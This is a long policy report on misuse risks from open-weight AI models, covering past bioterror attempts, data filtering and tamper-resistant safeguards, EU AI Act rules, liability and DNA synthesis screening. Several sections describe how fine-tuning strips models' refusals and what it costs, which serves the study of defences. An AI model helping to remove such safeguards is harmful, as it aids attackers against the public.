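Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had money, laboratories and scientifically trained members. In the early 1990s it tried several times to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin, but is not known to have killed anyone with either. It later used sarin, a chemical weapon, to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In Oregon in 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant food with salmonella, but nobody died.

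The deadliest modern biological attack in the United States was a series of letters containing anthrax, posted in 2001. They killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, though he died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the expertise, equipment and access that other attackers had lacked.

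Gupta and colleagues calculated how often known past attempts had led to a real attack, then compared this with experts' ratings of the plans that people in their trial had written with AI. For biology, the lower of the two expert panels' average ratings was a 7% chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6% chance of mass casualties. Both were below the historical thresholds. This makes sense, since some of the past attackers were far better prepared than a student with a day to write a plan.

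The record of past attempts is reassuring only if future attackers resemble past ones. It leaves out people who wanted to carry out an attack but didn't try because they knew they lacked the skill. If AI makes an attack look achievable, more people may try, and a larger share of them may succeed. Suppose that 20 groups attempt a biological attack over 30 years and one succeeds. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, four would succeed over the next 30 years, even though 90% of attempts would still fail.

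Aum's failure can also support either side. Money and scientific training were not enough for the group, which is a reason to doubt that a chatbot would be enough. But some of its mistakes were errors of knowledge and judgement that a well-informed adviser might have caught. Zhang and colleagues, like Karnofsky, think models may be reducing the expertise needed, but their trial was done entirely on computers, so it is weak evidence about practical skill.

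Any change will also be slow to appear in the record. If serious attempts occur only a few times a decade, chance could hide a doubling in their rate for many years. Governments will therefore have to rely mainly on laboratory trials, which need to include participants with some biological training and current open-weight models with their refusals removed. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

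## Can safeguards be made to survive fine-tuning?

Anyone who has a model's weights can train its refusals away, so researchers have looked for safeguards that keep a published model hard to misuse even after someone retrains it, a property called tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make retraining too slow, too expensive or too dependent on rare data to be worthwhile.

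Developers can try to make safeguards survive fine-tuning by removing dangerous material from the training data or by training the finished model to resist changes. Removing the material has worked better so far, at least in biology.

### Keeping dangerous material out

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, and later training mainly changes how it uses that knowledge. This is why removing gpt-oss's refusals was enough to reveal much of its ability in biology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it in pre-training. If developers keep the relevant material out of the pre-training data, an attacker must teach the model the subject from the beginning.

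Several companies said in 2025 that they filtered their training data for harmful content, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of filtering publicly. The team, which included researchers from AISI and the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in what the team had removed from that text.

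The filter first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". The strict version removed any document containing at least two of those terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a gentler version used a second program to check whether each suspect document was really about the subject. It removed only 4.96%, because the second program classified nearly half of the documents caught by the word search as harmless. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

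O'Brien and colleagues then asked the models harmless questions about weapons-related biology. They had to clean up the test first, because a model that always picked the longest of the four answers would have got 46% right without knowing any biology. When the models had to assess each answer separately instead of choosing from a list, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The team then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly weakened the safeguards added later. Most people who retrain a model are honest, but a company that adapts a model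 to its own documents could remove these later safeguards without noticing.

The filtering did not measurably harm the model's general knowledge, common sense, reading or grasp of school and college biology. But the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of the biology test because those subjects overlap with what they had removed. The result therefore gives little evidence of how filtering would affect vaccine researchers, who are among the people most likely to need the removed material.

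The models were also fairly weak and small, with less than 1/45 as many weights as GLM-5.3. A larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents a filter misses, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models will need stricter filtering.

### What a filtered model can still look up

A model that hasn't learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. A user could supply missing information by pasting in a document or connecting the model to a search engine.

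O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person who can search for the right document could read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may not understand the document, and language models are especially good at explaining difficult text. Web browsing also helped the retrained gpt-oss with biology.

On the other hand, a model trained without data on a subject may be bad at looking it up. Human experts find better answers online than beginners do, because they know what to search for and which results to distrust. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, but knew of nobody who had tested it on large ones. If a filtered model with a search engine is nearly as helpful as a model trained on the subject, filtering mostly protects against people who don't think to connect a search engine.

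O'Brien and colleagues tried adding a second safeguard that disrupts how a model processes text on the forbidden subject. It stopped the filtered model from answering even when given the summary. No defence they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text. They also tried teaching the model false biology, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the model's scores.

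### How much resistance is enough?

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much. Each test took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. Someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands, and Casper and colleagues warn that thousands may cost an attacker only tens of dollars.

The data may be harder to get than the computing power. *Deep Ignorance* used a harmless collection of 24,453 documents, which, together with the accompanying tests, cost more than $200,000. A collection of truly dangerous material would probably need rarer expertise. These obstacles could stop a lone individual, but if one capable team shares its retrained model, others can use it without collecting the data themselves.

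Two later studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and both give some reason to hope that filtering will work on larger models. Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, so that mostly harmless pages could stay in the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as bad at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. It made them slightly worse at biology, but not at other non-medical subjects. The filtered model also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered one, which answers a common worry that a model must understand a danger to refuse to help with it.

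The figure of 7,000 is how much filtering slows learning during pre-training. It doesn't mean that an attacker would have to work 7,000 times as hard, because an attacker can teach a finished model the missing subject much faster by fine-tuning it. Rathi and Radford found that their best filter withstood fine-tuning about 13 times as long as a leading method for suppressing knowledge after pre-training.

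Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, November 2026) went further. They removed medical documents, then used some of them at intervals during pre-training to push the model away from predicting medical text correctly. Undoing this took three times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone in their smallest model, and 20 times as much in a model with about a billion weights, so this method also seems to improve with scale.

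Even the combined method lasted for only about 2.1 million tokens of medical text, roughly the length of 300 research papers, compared with about 100,000 tokens for filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi state that retraining overcame every method they tested. Filtering has also proved fragile in biological design tools. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) restored the lost performance with about $80 of computing in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

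Glarou and Jaggi's figure of 100,000 tokens is far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the researchers measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested models by asking them questions. A model might pick up the vocabulary and style of a subject long before it learns enough facts to answer questions correctly. The studies also covered different subjects and used models of different sizes. Until researchers agree on a test, a claim that a safeguard resists a certain number of tokens means little unless the testers describe what they were trying to restore.

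### Training a model to resist tampering

The other approach changes the finished model rather than its training data. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes one version, in which the developer simulates harmful retraining, then adjusts the original weights so that the model would still behave safely after that retraining. The developer repeats this many times, hoping that the safe behaviour will also survive retraining by a real attacker.

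This approach is attractive because a developer could apply it to an existing model without repeating the most expensive part of training or giving up useful knowledge. Outside testers have defeated the published versions, generally within several hundred steps of further training. Casper and colleagues note that the inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. Methods that withstand more training also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

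Safeguards have held up better in their inventors' tests than in outsiders' tests, which is a reason for caution about filtering too. Most of the evidence for filtering comes from people who tested their own filters and may have missed the most effective way to undo them. There is better reason to expect filtering to last, though, because it is meant to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place, rather than to suppress it afterward.

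### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works when an ability depends on precise facts found in a small share of the documents. It works less well on general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can pick up from almost any text. The knowledge needed for a biological weapon is fairly specialised, so a developer can remove much of the literature on dangerous viruses and still sell a model that translates contracts and explains photosynthesis.

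Hacking is different because it relies on the skills needed to write and defend software. Someone looking for a way into a program has to read its code, understand what it is supposed to do and notice where it might go wrong, much as a programmer does when fixing a bug. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses strong coding as its example of an ability that is highly valuable to legitimate users but could also help with attacks. A developer who filtered out enough material to make a model useless for hacking would probably also make it bad at programming, and few customers would want it.

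A developer could remove only the most obvious material about attacks from the training data, such as instructions for breaking into particular systems, which might slow down a novice. But most of gpt-oss's failures at hacking came from poor planning rather than a lack of security knowledge, so a model could get better at hacking without such material. Models can also learn by trial and error, as GLM-5.3 did when Z.ai let it practise finding flaws. A developer can choose not to provide that practice, but someone else could later provide it to an open-weight model that is already good at programming.

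Hackers also rely on new information. The Firefox fixes that GLM-5.3 used in Epoch AI's study didn't exist when Z.ai trained the model, so filtering the training data could not have removed them.

Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive security skills as an unsolved problem. Somebody may solve it, but no public result for hacking is comparable to *Deep Ignorance*. Even in biology, related knowledge is hard to separate cleanly. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppressing a model's medical knowledge harmed its knowledge of biology more than its knowledge of other subjects.

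### Where researchers agree

After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies, government institutes and universities, set out shared priorities for AI safety research. They think careful filtering of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release, and recommend that developers share their filters, since no company gains from having weapons instructions in its data. They also say that nobody yet knows which abilities filtering can control, and that society has to prepare for misuse because prevention alone is unreliable once weights are public.

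Such wide agreement carries some weight, especially among competing companies. But it is less independent of the other evidence than it looks, because Stephen Casper was a lead writer of the Singapore priorities, joint first author of *Deep Ignorance* and the lead author of the paper on open technical problems.

Developers are well behind the research. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for ten open-weight models. Six models' documents mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Some developers may have done more than they reported. Filtering training data can also fail, and Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that the filter it used for gpt-oss was ineffective.

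### What a developer could truthfully promise

A developer that had done this work well could report what kind of material it removed from the training data, how the published model scored on particular tests, and how much retraining an outside team had tried without restoring the missing knowledge. A government or hosting company could use this information to estimate what an attacker would need, and other researchers could check the scores and repeat the retraining.

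Outsiders couldn't easily check whether a developer had filtered its training data. In principle, the developer could use cryptography to prove that it had left certain data out without revealing the rest. But Casper and colleagues say that such a proof would take far too much computing power for a training run on trillions of pieces of data, so outsiders must take the developer's word or inspect the data directly.

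No developer can honestly promise that a published model will stay harmless whatever people do to it, or that it will be unable to use dangerous information someone supplies. The developer of a capable programming model can promise very little about hacking beyond its test results. Thinking Machines Lab says it is researching whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence, and does not claim to have succeeded.

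The distinction matters in practice because developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Filtering can support that decision if the developer has tested the filtered model against serious retraining and with a search engine attached, but using a filter is, by itself, weak evidence of safety.

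Filtering new models also leaves the old ones available. An attacker who finds a filtered model unhelpful can download one of the open-weight models that beat experts on written biology tests. Filtering would therefore help most with future models that would otherwise know more about dangerous biology than any model already in circulation.

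## What can rules on applications do, and where do they stop?

Since safeguards can't guarantee that a published model stays harmless, many people favour application-level rules, which regulate whoever uses the model. These rules work for companies that want to stay in business. They do much less to restrain people who intend to attack a hospital or make a biological weapon, and where they fail depends on who the attacker is.

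### The parts of a rule

A rule on applications has to specify a use, a responsible party and what that party must do. The authorities also need a way to detect breaches and a substantial penalty for them. The table shows these parts in the European Union's AI Act, which covers software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act, which covers hacking with or without AI.

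| Part | Emergency triage under the EU AI Act | Hacking under British law |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Deciding which patients to treat first | Getting into a computer without permission |
| Responsible party | The firm that supplies the software and the hospital that uses it | Whoever does it |
| Duty | For the hospital: follow the instructions, have competent staff oversee the system, suspend it if it seems dangerous | Don't do it |
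| Detection | Automatic logs kept for at least six months, and reports of serious incidents | Complaints from victims and police investigation |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Two years in prison for access alone, life for the gravest attacks |

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the uses that the Act calls high-risk. It covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Examples include emergency triage, software that ranks job applicants, and software that keeps a gas or water supply safe. Classification depends on the purpose the supplier intends, so the same open-weight model can be part of a high-risk triage system in a hospital and of an ordinary recipe app.

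The hospital's duties in the table come from the European Commission's text of *Article 26*. The fines come from the Council of the EU's 2024 text of the Act, which caps them at the higher of the two maximum figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. The maximum fine is therefore €30 million for a firm with worldwide sales of €1 billion and €60,000 for one with sales of €2 million.

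None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU had planned to start applying them in August 2026, but in July it postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because the technical standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety laws. The National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples of such products.

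The Act also bans a few practices outright, and those bans are in force. The newest, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Neither the bans nor the high-risk list mentions hacking or biological weapons. The high-risk list is meant for lawful activities that can go wrong, so its requirements, such as adequate human oversight, would make little sense for ransomware.

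Criminal law covers both dangers instead. Countries that have joined the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime must make it a crime to break into computers. Almost every country belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids governments to develop or keep such weapons, and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires states to outlaw them for private groups. In the United States, making a biological weapon, or attempting or conspiring to make one, can bring a life sentence. These laws apply whatever tool is used. A person who steals a clinic's records commits the same crime with GLM-5.3 as with a stolen password, so a new offence of hacking with AI would add little beyond a longer sentence.

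### The case for regulating uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and based its rules on how AI is used. In May 2023, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked a US Senate committee to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. By then, the debate had begun to focus on general-purpose models, which aren't built for any particular use.

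The debate over regulation peaked in California in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models themselves. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to The Hill. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to shut down any model they directly controlled, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher with her own start-up, argued that it would harm American innovation, Fortune (2024) reported.

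Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it would have imposed strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone would use the model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law on large ones could give the public a "false sense of security".

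The warning about small models was reasonable, but it doesn't support regulating uses instead. If a small model could help someone make a weapon, the remedy would be to test small models too. SB 1047 would also have done less about open weights than the debate suggested, because the duty to shut a model down would not have covered copies on other people's computers, which the developer doesn't directly control.

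Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, made the opposing case a few days before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. Harris, a former Meta employee, objected to proposed exemptions for open models, arguing that licences don't restrain criminals or hostile states and that developers can't monitor or recall published weights. Harris called for a pause in new open releases until developers met a set of safety requirements, and for developers to be liable for misuse they could reasonably have foreseen. Harris had set out to find rules specific to open models, but concluded that almost all the rules worth having should apply to closed models too.

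People who favour regulating uses have since refined their position. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) gives the fullest recent version. Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, describes himself as firmly in favour of open weights. He points out that a model on its own only produces text. If it writes a command to delete a database, nothing happens unless somebody has connected the model to the database and given it permission. That person could also have required human approval or kept a backup. Harm depends on such choices, so Buytaert thinks legal duties should fall on whoever makes them.

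Model developers would therefore be responsible for testing and for the decision to release. Sites that distribute weights would be responsible for showing where a file came from and that nobody has tampered with it, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this with road safety, where manufacturers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and many American states can hold a bar liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. He once wanted something like the US drug regulator for software, but dropped the idea because the regulator approves a drug for particular purposes, while a general-purpose model has a great many uses.

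That general usefulness is a serious reason not to restrict models lightly. The ability that let GLM-5.3 attack Firefox in Epoch AI's study also uncovered a flaw that Mozilla then fixed. A rule against the ability would have stopped both, while a rule against breaking into other people's computers would stop only the attack. Stout (2026) makes a similar point about defence in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. Billions of devices need help with tasks such as spotting fraudulent emails, and he thinks free models that run locally may be the only affordable way to provide it.

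Stout thinks governments should instead regulate access to models, concentrating on the API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. The company that runs the API can see new accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before a regulator could. Stout's example is rivals copying closed models by sending them huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has said that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

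The example supports Stout's view of who is best placed to notice misuse, though it also suggests that a company can miss a lot even when it is looking. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines does not go through an API that a company could police.

Buytaert's argument has a related gap, because permissions, logs and human approval prevent harm only when the person who builds the product wants to prevent it. An attacker who downloads the weights is the developer, the product builder and the user, and controls every choice that Buytaert wants to regulate except the original decision to publish. He partly accepts this, since he calls a release effectively irreversible and would let a government block one if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophic he means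 mass casualties or something comparable, so ordinary cybercrime wouldn't qualify. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, but he thought one would eventually appear.

The disagreement is narrower than it was in 2024. Buytaert accepts duties on developers, and Harris accepted in 2023 that many open models pose no threat. The remaining dispute is over how much danger can be dealt with by rules on everyone who handles a model after its developer releases it.

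### Four users, one rule

Suppose the EU added hacking and laboratory work with dangerous pathogens to the AI Act's high-risk list and changed nothing else in the Act. This is the most favorable case for an application-level rule, and the EU could do it, since the Act requires the Commission to review the list every year.

A firm in Lyon fine-tunes an open-weight model to rank patients in emergency departments, which is already on the list of high-risk uses. The firm is responsible because it sells the product under its own name. The European Commission's text of *Article 25* would make it responsible even if it had only adapted someone else's general-purpose system for this purpose. The hospitals keep logs and report failures. A fine would hurt the firm, though less than losing its customers would. The rule works at every step, but it is weakest on information, because the firm has to agree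 with the model's developer on what technical help it will get. An open-source licence does not excuse the developer of a general-purpose model from this, but a developer on another continent who gave the weights away may be slow to answer.

The Lyon firm was never going to attack anybody, so in its case the rule prevents accidents. The Act also helps protect potential victims of an attack by requiring high-risk systems to resist tampering. This would make the triage software, or the safety controls of a waterworks, harder to sabotage, but it would not protect the rest of the hospital's network.

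Another case is a company in Rotterdam that rents out access to open-weight models whose refusals other people have removed. The rule fails here because the definitions attached to Article 2 of the EU AI Act go by the purpose that a supplier states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The company would be supplying a high-risk system if it advertised a hacking assistant, but it probably isn't if it advertises an assistant with no restrictions and names no use. Legislators could rewrite the rule to cover any model able to attack a computer, but it would then cover every good programming model.

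The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models probably wouldn't apply to the company either. Someone who modifies a model takes on these duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold of one third of the original model's training computation, and removing refusals, even from a very capable model, takes far less.

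The third user is a gang that extorts money from European hospitals and lives in a country that won't extradite its members. The Act covers users outside the EU if the output of their system is used inside it, which arguably includes an attack on a hospital in Poland. The gang would therefore have to assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep logs for six months and notify the authorities of serious incidents, but it will ignore these duties. Detection still partly works, because the hospital knows that something has happened and investigators can sometimes tell who did it. The penalty fails completely, because the fine is based on turnover and the gang has never filed accounts.

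The Act may not apply to attackers who work for a government, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The last user is a person at home in the EU who has a grievance and has downloaded a model. The rule fails earlier here than it did for the gang, because it doesn't make this person a responsible party. The Act places no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the European Commission's text of *Recital 13* leaves them out of the definition of a deployer. The exemption is sensible, since without it people would have to keep logs of everyday uses such as planning a holiday. A court might well decide that preparing an attack isn't purely personal, in which case the person would have a duty under the Act. But nobody would know they had broken it, because the model runs on a private machine and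 the only logs are the attacker's own.

Criminal law applies to everyone, including people at home. It defines the offence and carries a heavy penalty, so it fails only when an offence goes undetected. A government could try to detect more offences by requiring every private computer to run software that reports how people use AI models. Few democracies would accept this, and the software could not send reports from a computer with no internet connection.

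### Making hosts and distributors pay

The Rotterdam company looks like the easiest of these cases to fix, because it has an address and a bank account and could see what its customers were doing if it looked. Stout argues that firms providing access to models may often be the "least-cost avoider", the economists' term for the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Buytaert's bar comparison also applies here, since a host that keeps serving a customer whose requests plainly concern a live attack on somebody's network is much like a bartender who keeps serving a drunk customer.

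Making hosts liable for cyberattacks would probably do some good, but lawsuits are a poor way to do it. To win damages, a hospital that had been attacked would have to show that the attacker used that host's model, and investigators can rarely tell what wrote the code. A simpler approach would be to require hosts to know their customers, keep records and act on obvious signs of crime, and to fine those that don't. The authority would then have to prove only that the host had broken the duty. Some criminals would move to hosts in other countries or buy their own machines, but both take money and effort, and attacks are common enough that even a small reduction would be worthwhile.

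Sites that only distribute the files can't see what happens after a download, but the law could require them to remove models openly advertised as having no safeguards. This would put off casual users, but it may not stop a model from spreading. Harris gives the example of GPT-4chan, which its maker had trained to produce hate speech. By the time Hugging Face took it down, people had downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and it was still available elsewhere. The AI Act also keeps the EU's existing protections for online intermediaries, under which a host generally isn't liable for what its users upload until it learns that the material is illegal.

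The EU's new ban on sexual images goes further and puts a duty on the maker of the system. A company may not sell or give away an AI system intended to produce such images. It also may not offer one that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce them, unless it has taken reasonable precautions, such as cleaning the training data or training the system to refuse. The ban also applies to open-source releases, but what a developer must do to correct misuse depends partly on how it released the system.

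A similar rule for hacking or biology would do little about fine-tuning, as the explanatory text of Regulation 2026/1744 shows. Under that text, makers should allow for people who get round the precautions "without significant technical modification", but it doesn't specify whether an afternoon of cheap fine-tuning counts as significant. If it does, a developer of open weights could comply by relying on refusals that a moderately skilled person can remove. If it doesn't, hardly any capable open-weight model could comply, so the ban would in effect be a form of release control.

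Misuse is also harder to recognise in cybersecurity and biology than in sexual imagery. An inspector can usually recognise a sexual image of a real person, and then has to establish whether that person consented. A working exploit looks the same whether a criminal or a software company asked for it. Legitimate and harmful work are almost as hard to tell apart in biology, because vaccine research can resemble weapons research.

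Another reason liability is much weaker against a biological attack is that the damage could far exceed the host's assets. If a host has $5 million and one of its customers causes $10 billion of damage, a court can take at most 0.05% of the loss from the host, so the host has far less reason to be careful than the danger would justify. Compulsory insurance would help if any insurer could work out a price. The duty to look for suspicious customers beforehand is more valuable, since no payment afterwards would make up for an epidemic, but it doesn't affect someone who never uses a host.

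### Punishment and policing

Supporters of application-level rules can fairly say that every criminal law has this problem, since offenders don't register themselves. Laws against burglary work by catching some burglars and deterring others, and they don't need to control the supply of tools that burglars use.

This is a good reply for most cybercrime. Criminals who want money have to attack repeatedly, and each attack gives the police another chance to catch them. If a gang ran a 5% risk of arrest with every attack, its chance of being arrested within 20 attacks would be about 64%. Gangs also have to recruit people, rent servers and launder their takings, which leaves a trail whichever model they use. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, so money spent on investigators would probably do more than a new law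 about AI.

Police have had mixed success against gangs abroad. In February 2024 police from several countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, a gang that locked victims' files and demanded payment, but it was back online within a week. In May American prosecutors charged a Russian man they described as its leader. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, so the charge mainly limited where he could travel. Still, the police made LockBit's business more expensive and less trusted without arresting him. They can do this whether or not a gang uses AI. But if open-weight models let many more people commit such crimes, police who already struggle with the current number would need more staff or would investigate a smaller share.

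Society can also tolerate a fairly high failure rate in stopping cybercrime. Banks treat some fraud as a cost of doing business, and a company can usually pay to restore its files. This isn't true of all cybercrime, since an attack on a hospital can kill patients. But even a serious attack reveals the method used, and defenders can repair the flaw before most other criminals exploit it.

Deterrence is useful against biological weapons too. If fear of prison stopped three in ten of the people who would otherwise try to make one, it would lower the danger by roughly a third, and few other policies could do as much. But one of the remaining seven might still cause an epidemic, and those seven are likely to be the people least worried by punishment, because they expect to die in the attack, think God or history is on their side, or believe that nobody will find them. The last belief has some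 basis, since the FBI's main suspect in the anthrax letters of 2001 remained free for nearly seven years.

Laws on biological weapons make preparation a crime, so the police can act before an attack. They can infiltrate a group, pose as a seller of materials or follow up a warning from a worried relative. But they can still miss a lot, as they did with Aum Shinrikyo. In June 1994 the group released sarin in the Japanese city of Matsumoto and killed several people. The police suspected a local man who had nothing to do with the attack, and nine months later the group attacked the Tokyo subway.

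A person working alone with a downloaded model would give the police much less to notice than a group of Aum's size did. The signs would mostly appear away from the computer, such as an odd order for equipment or a remark to a colleague, and the police would hear about them only if somebody was checking or decided to call.

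## What can DNA suppliers, cloud providers and software makers stop?

Attackers who ignore the law may still need goods or services from legitimate companies. Someone planning a biological attack might have to buy DNA from a firm that checks its customers, and someone planning a cyberattack might rent computers from a firm that keeps records. A cyberattacker also needs a system they can break into, and its owner can make that harder without knowing who the attacker is. Checks by suppliers work best when attackers have few suppliers to choose from and can't do the suppliers' work themselves.

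### How DNA suppliers check an order

A laboratory can order DNA by sending the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA chemically and ships it. The industry calls these products synthetic nucleic acids, a term that also covers RNA. Companies can make longer and longer pieces, and scientists have assembled them into genes and even the complete genomes of bacteria and viruses (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

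A DNA supplier that screens its orders checks who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason to want the material. It also runs software that compares the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, an employee investigates and may ask for more information, refuse the order or report it. The supplier needs to check both the customer and the sequence because a vaccine researcher and an attacker might order the same sequence.

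A modified model may help someone plan a biological weapon, but it can't make the DNA, so screening DNA orders puts a check between the plan and the physical material. This check matters most against lone novices, who are unlikely to have the equipment or colleagues to do without a supplier.

However, not every biological attack needs synthetic DNA. Aum Shinrikyo, the Rajneesh group and the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters all did without it. 王 reports that, according to Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, not every future attack will need it either, because scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch. Screening therefore protects against one route to a weapon, though AI design tools will probably make that route more important.

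### The law in late 2026

| Place | Rule | Who has to follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of 5 November 2026 | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want their custom | In phases, with full force in October 2027 |
| European Union | Part of the proposed Biotech Act | Suppliers of certain high-risk products and of DNA-making machines | Not yet law |
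| United Kingdom | Guidance from 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Ministers are considering legislation |

The United States has gone furthest. Its new policy applies to federally funded research, as did the previous framework from April 2024, which relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test the screening systems, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. They must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years.

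NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a grantee that buys from an unapproved supplier can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also notes that verified screening systems will report suspicious orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. This is an important improvement because a person whose order is only refused can try another supplier.

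The policy's main gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. An amateur working at home, for example, has no federal grant to lose. The policy does cover the many trained scientists who work at universities with federal money, and they could probably get more out of a model than novices could.

Suppliers that have already paid for verified software may decide to screen private orders too, since doing so adds little cost. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Science* that he hopes the policy will push companies to do this. But NTI observes that firms with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost of screening. Those firms may make up a small part of the market, but an attacker needs to find only one that doesn't screen.

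The policy also has less visible weaknesses. Esvelt finds some of the key wording vague and thinks the minimum length leaves room for evasion. NIST has a lot to do in a short time, with too little money set aside for it. A future president could also revise the policy.

Congress could close the main gap by passing a bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026. It would have the Commerce Department regulate gene synthesis providers, whoever their customers are. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks support the bill, according to the Office of Senator Cotton. Regulation would help companies that screen carefully, because they now have to compete with firms that save money by not screening. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for compulsory screening,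 according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies also have an interest in screening by DNA suppliers, which costs them nothing and may reduce the pressure to restrict their models.

That bill and a similar one in the House will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them and pass a single law early in the next Congress.

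The EU's proposed screening rules are part of the Biotech Act, a bill mainly meant to make European health biotechnology more competitive while keeping safety standards high (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* says the proposal would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and create a group to watch for new dangers, including those from AI models. Some member states have no screening rules and others have different ones, so a careful supplier can face both extra paperwork and cheaper rivals. The Commission published the proposal in December 2025. Full negotiations hadn't started by June 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Bridging the gap*. No EU-wide duty to screen appears to be in force.

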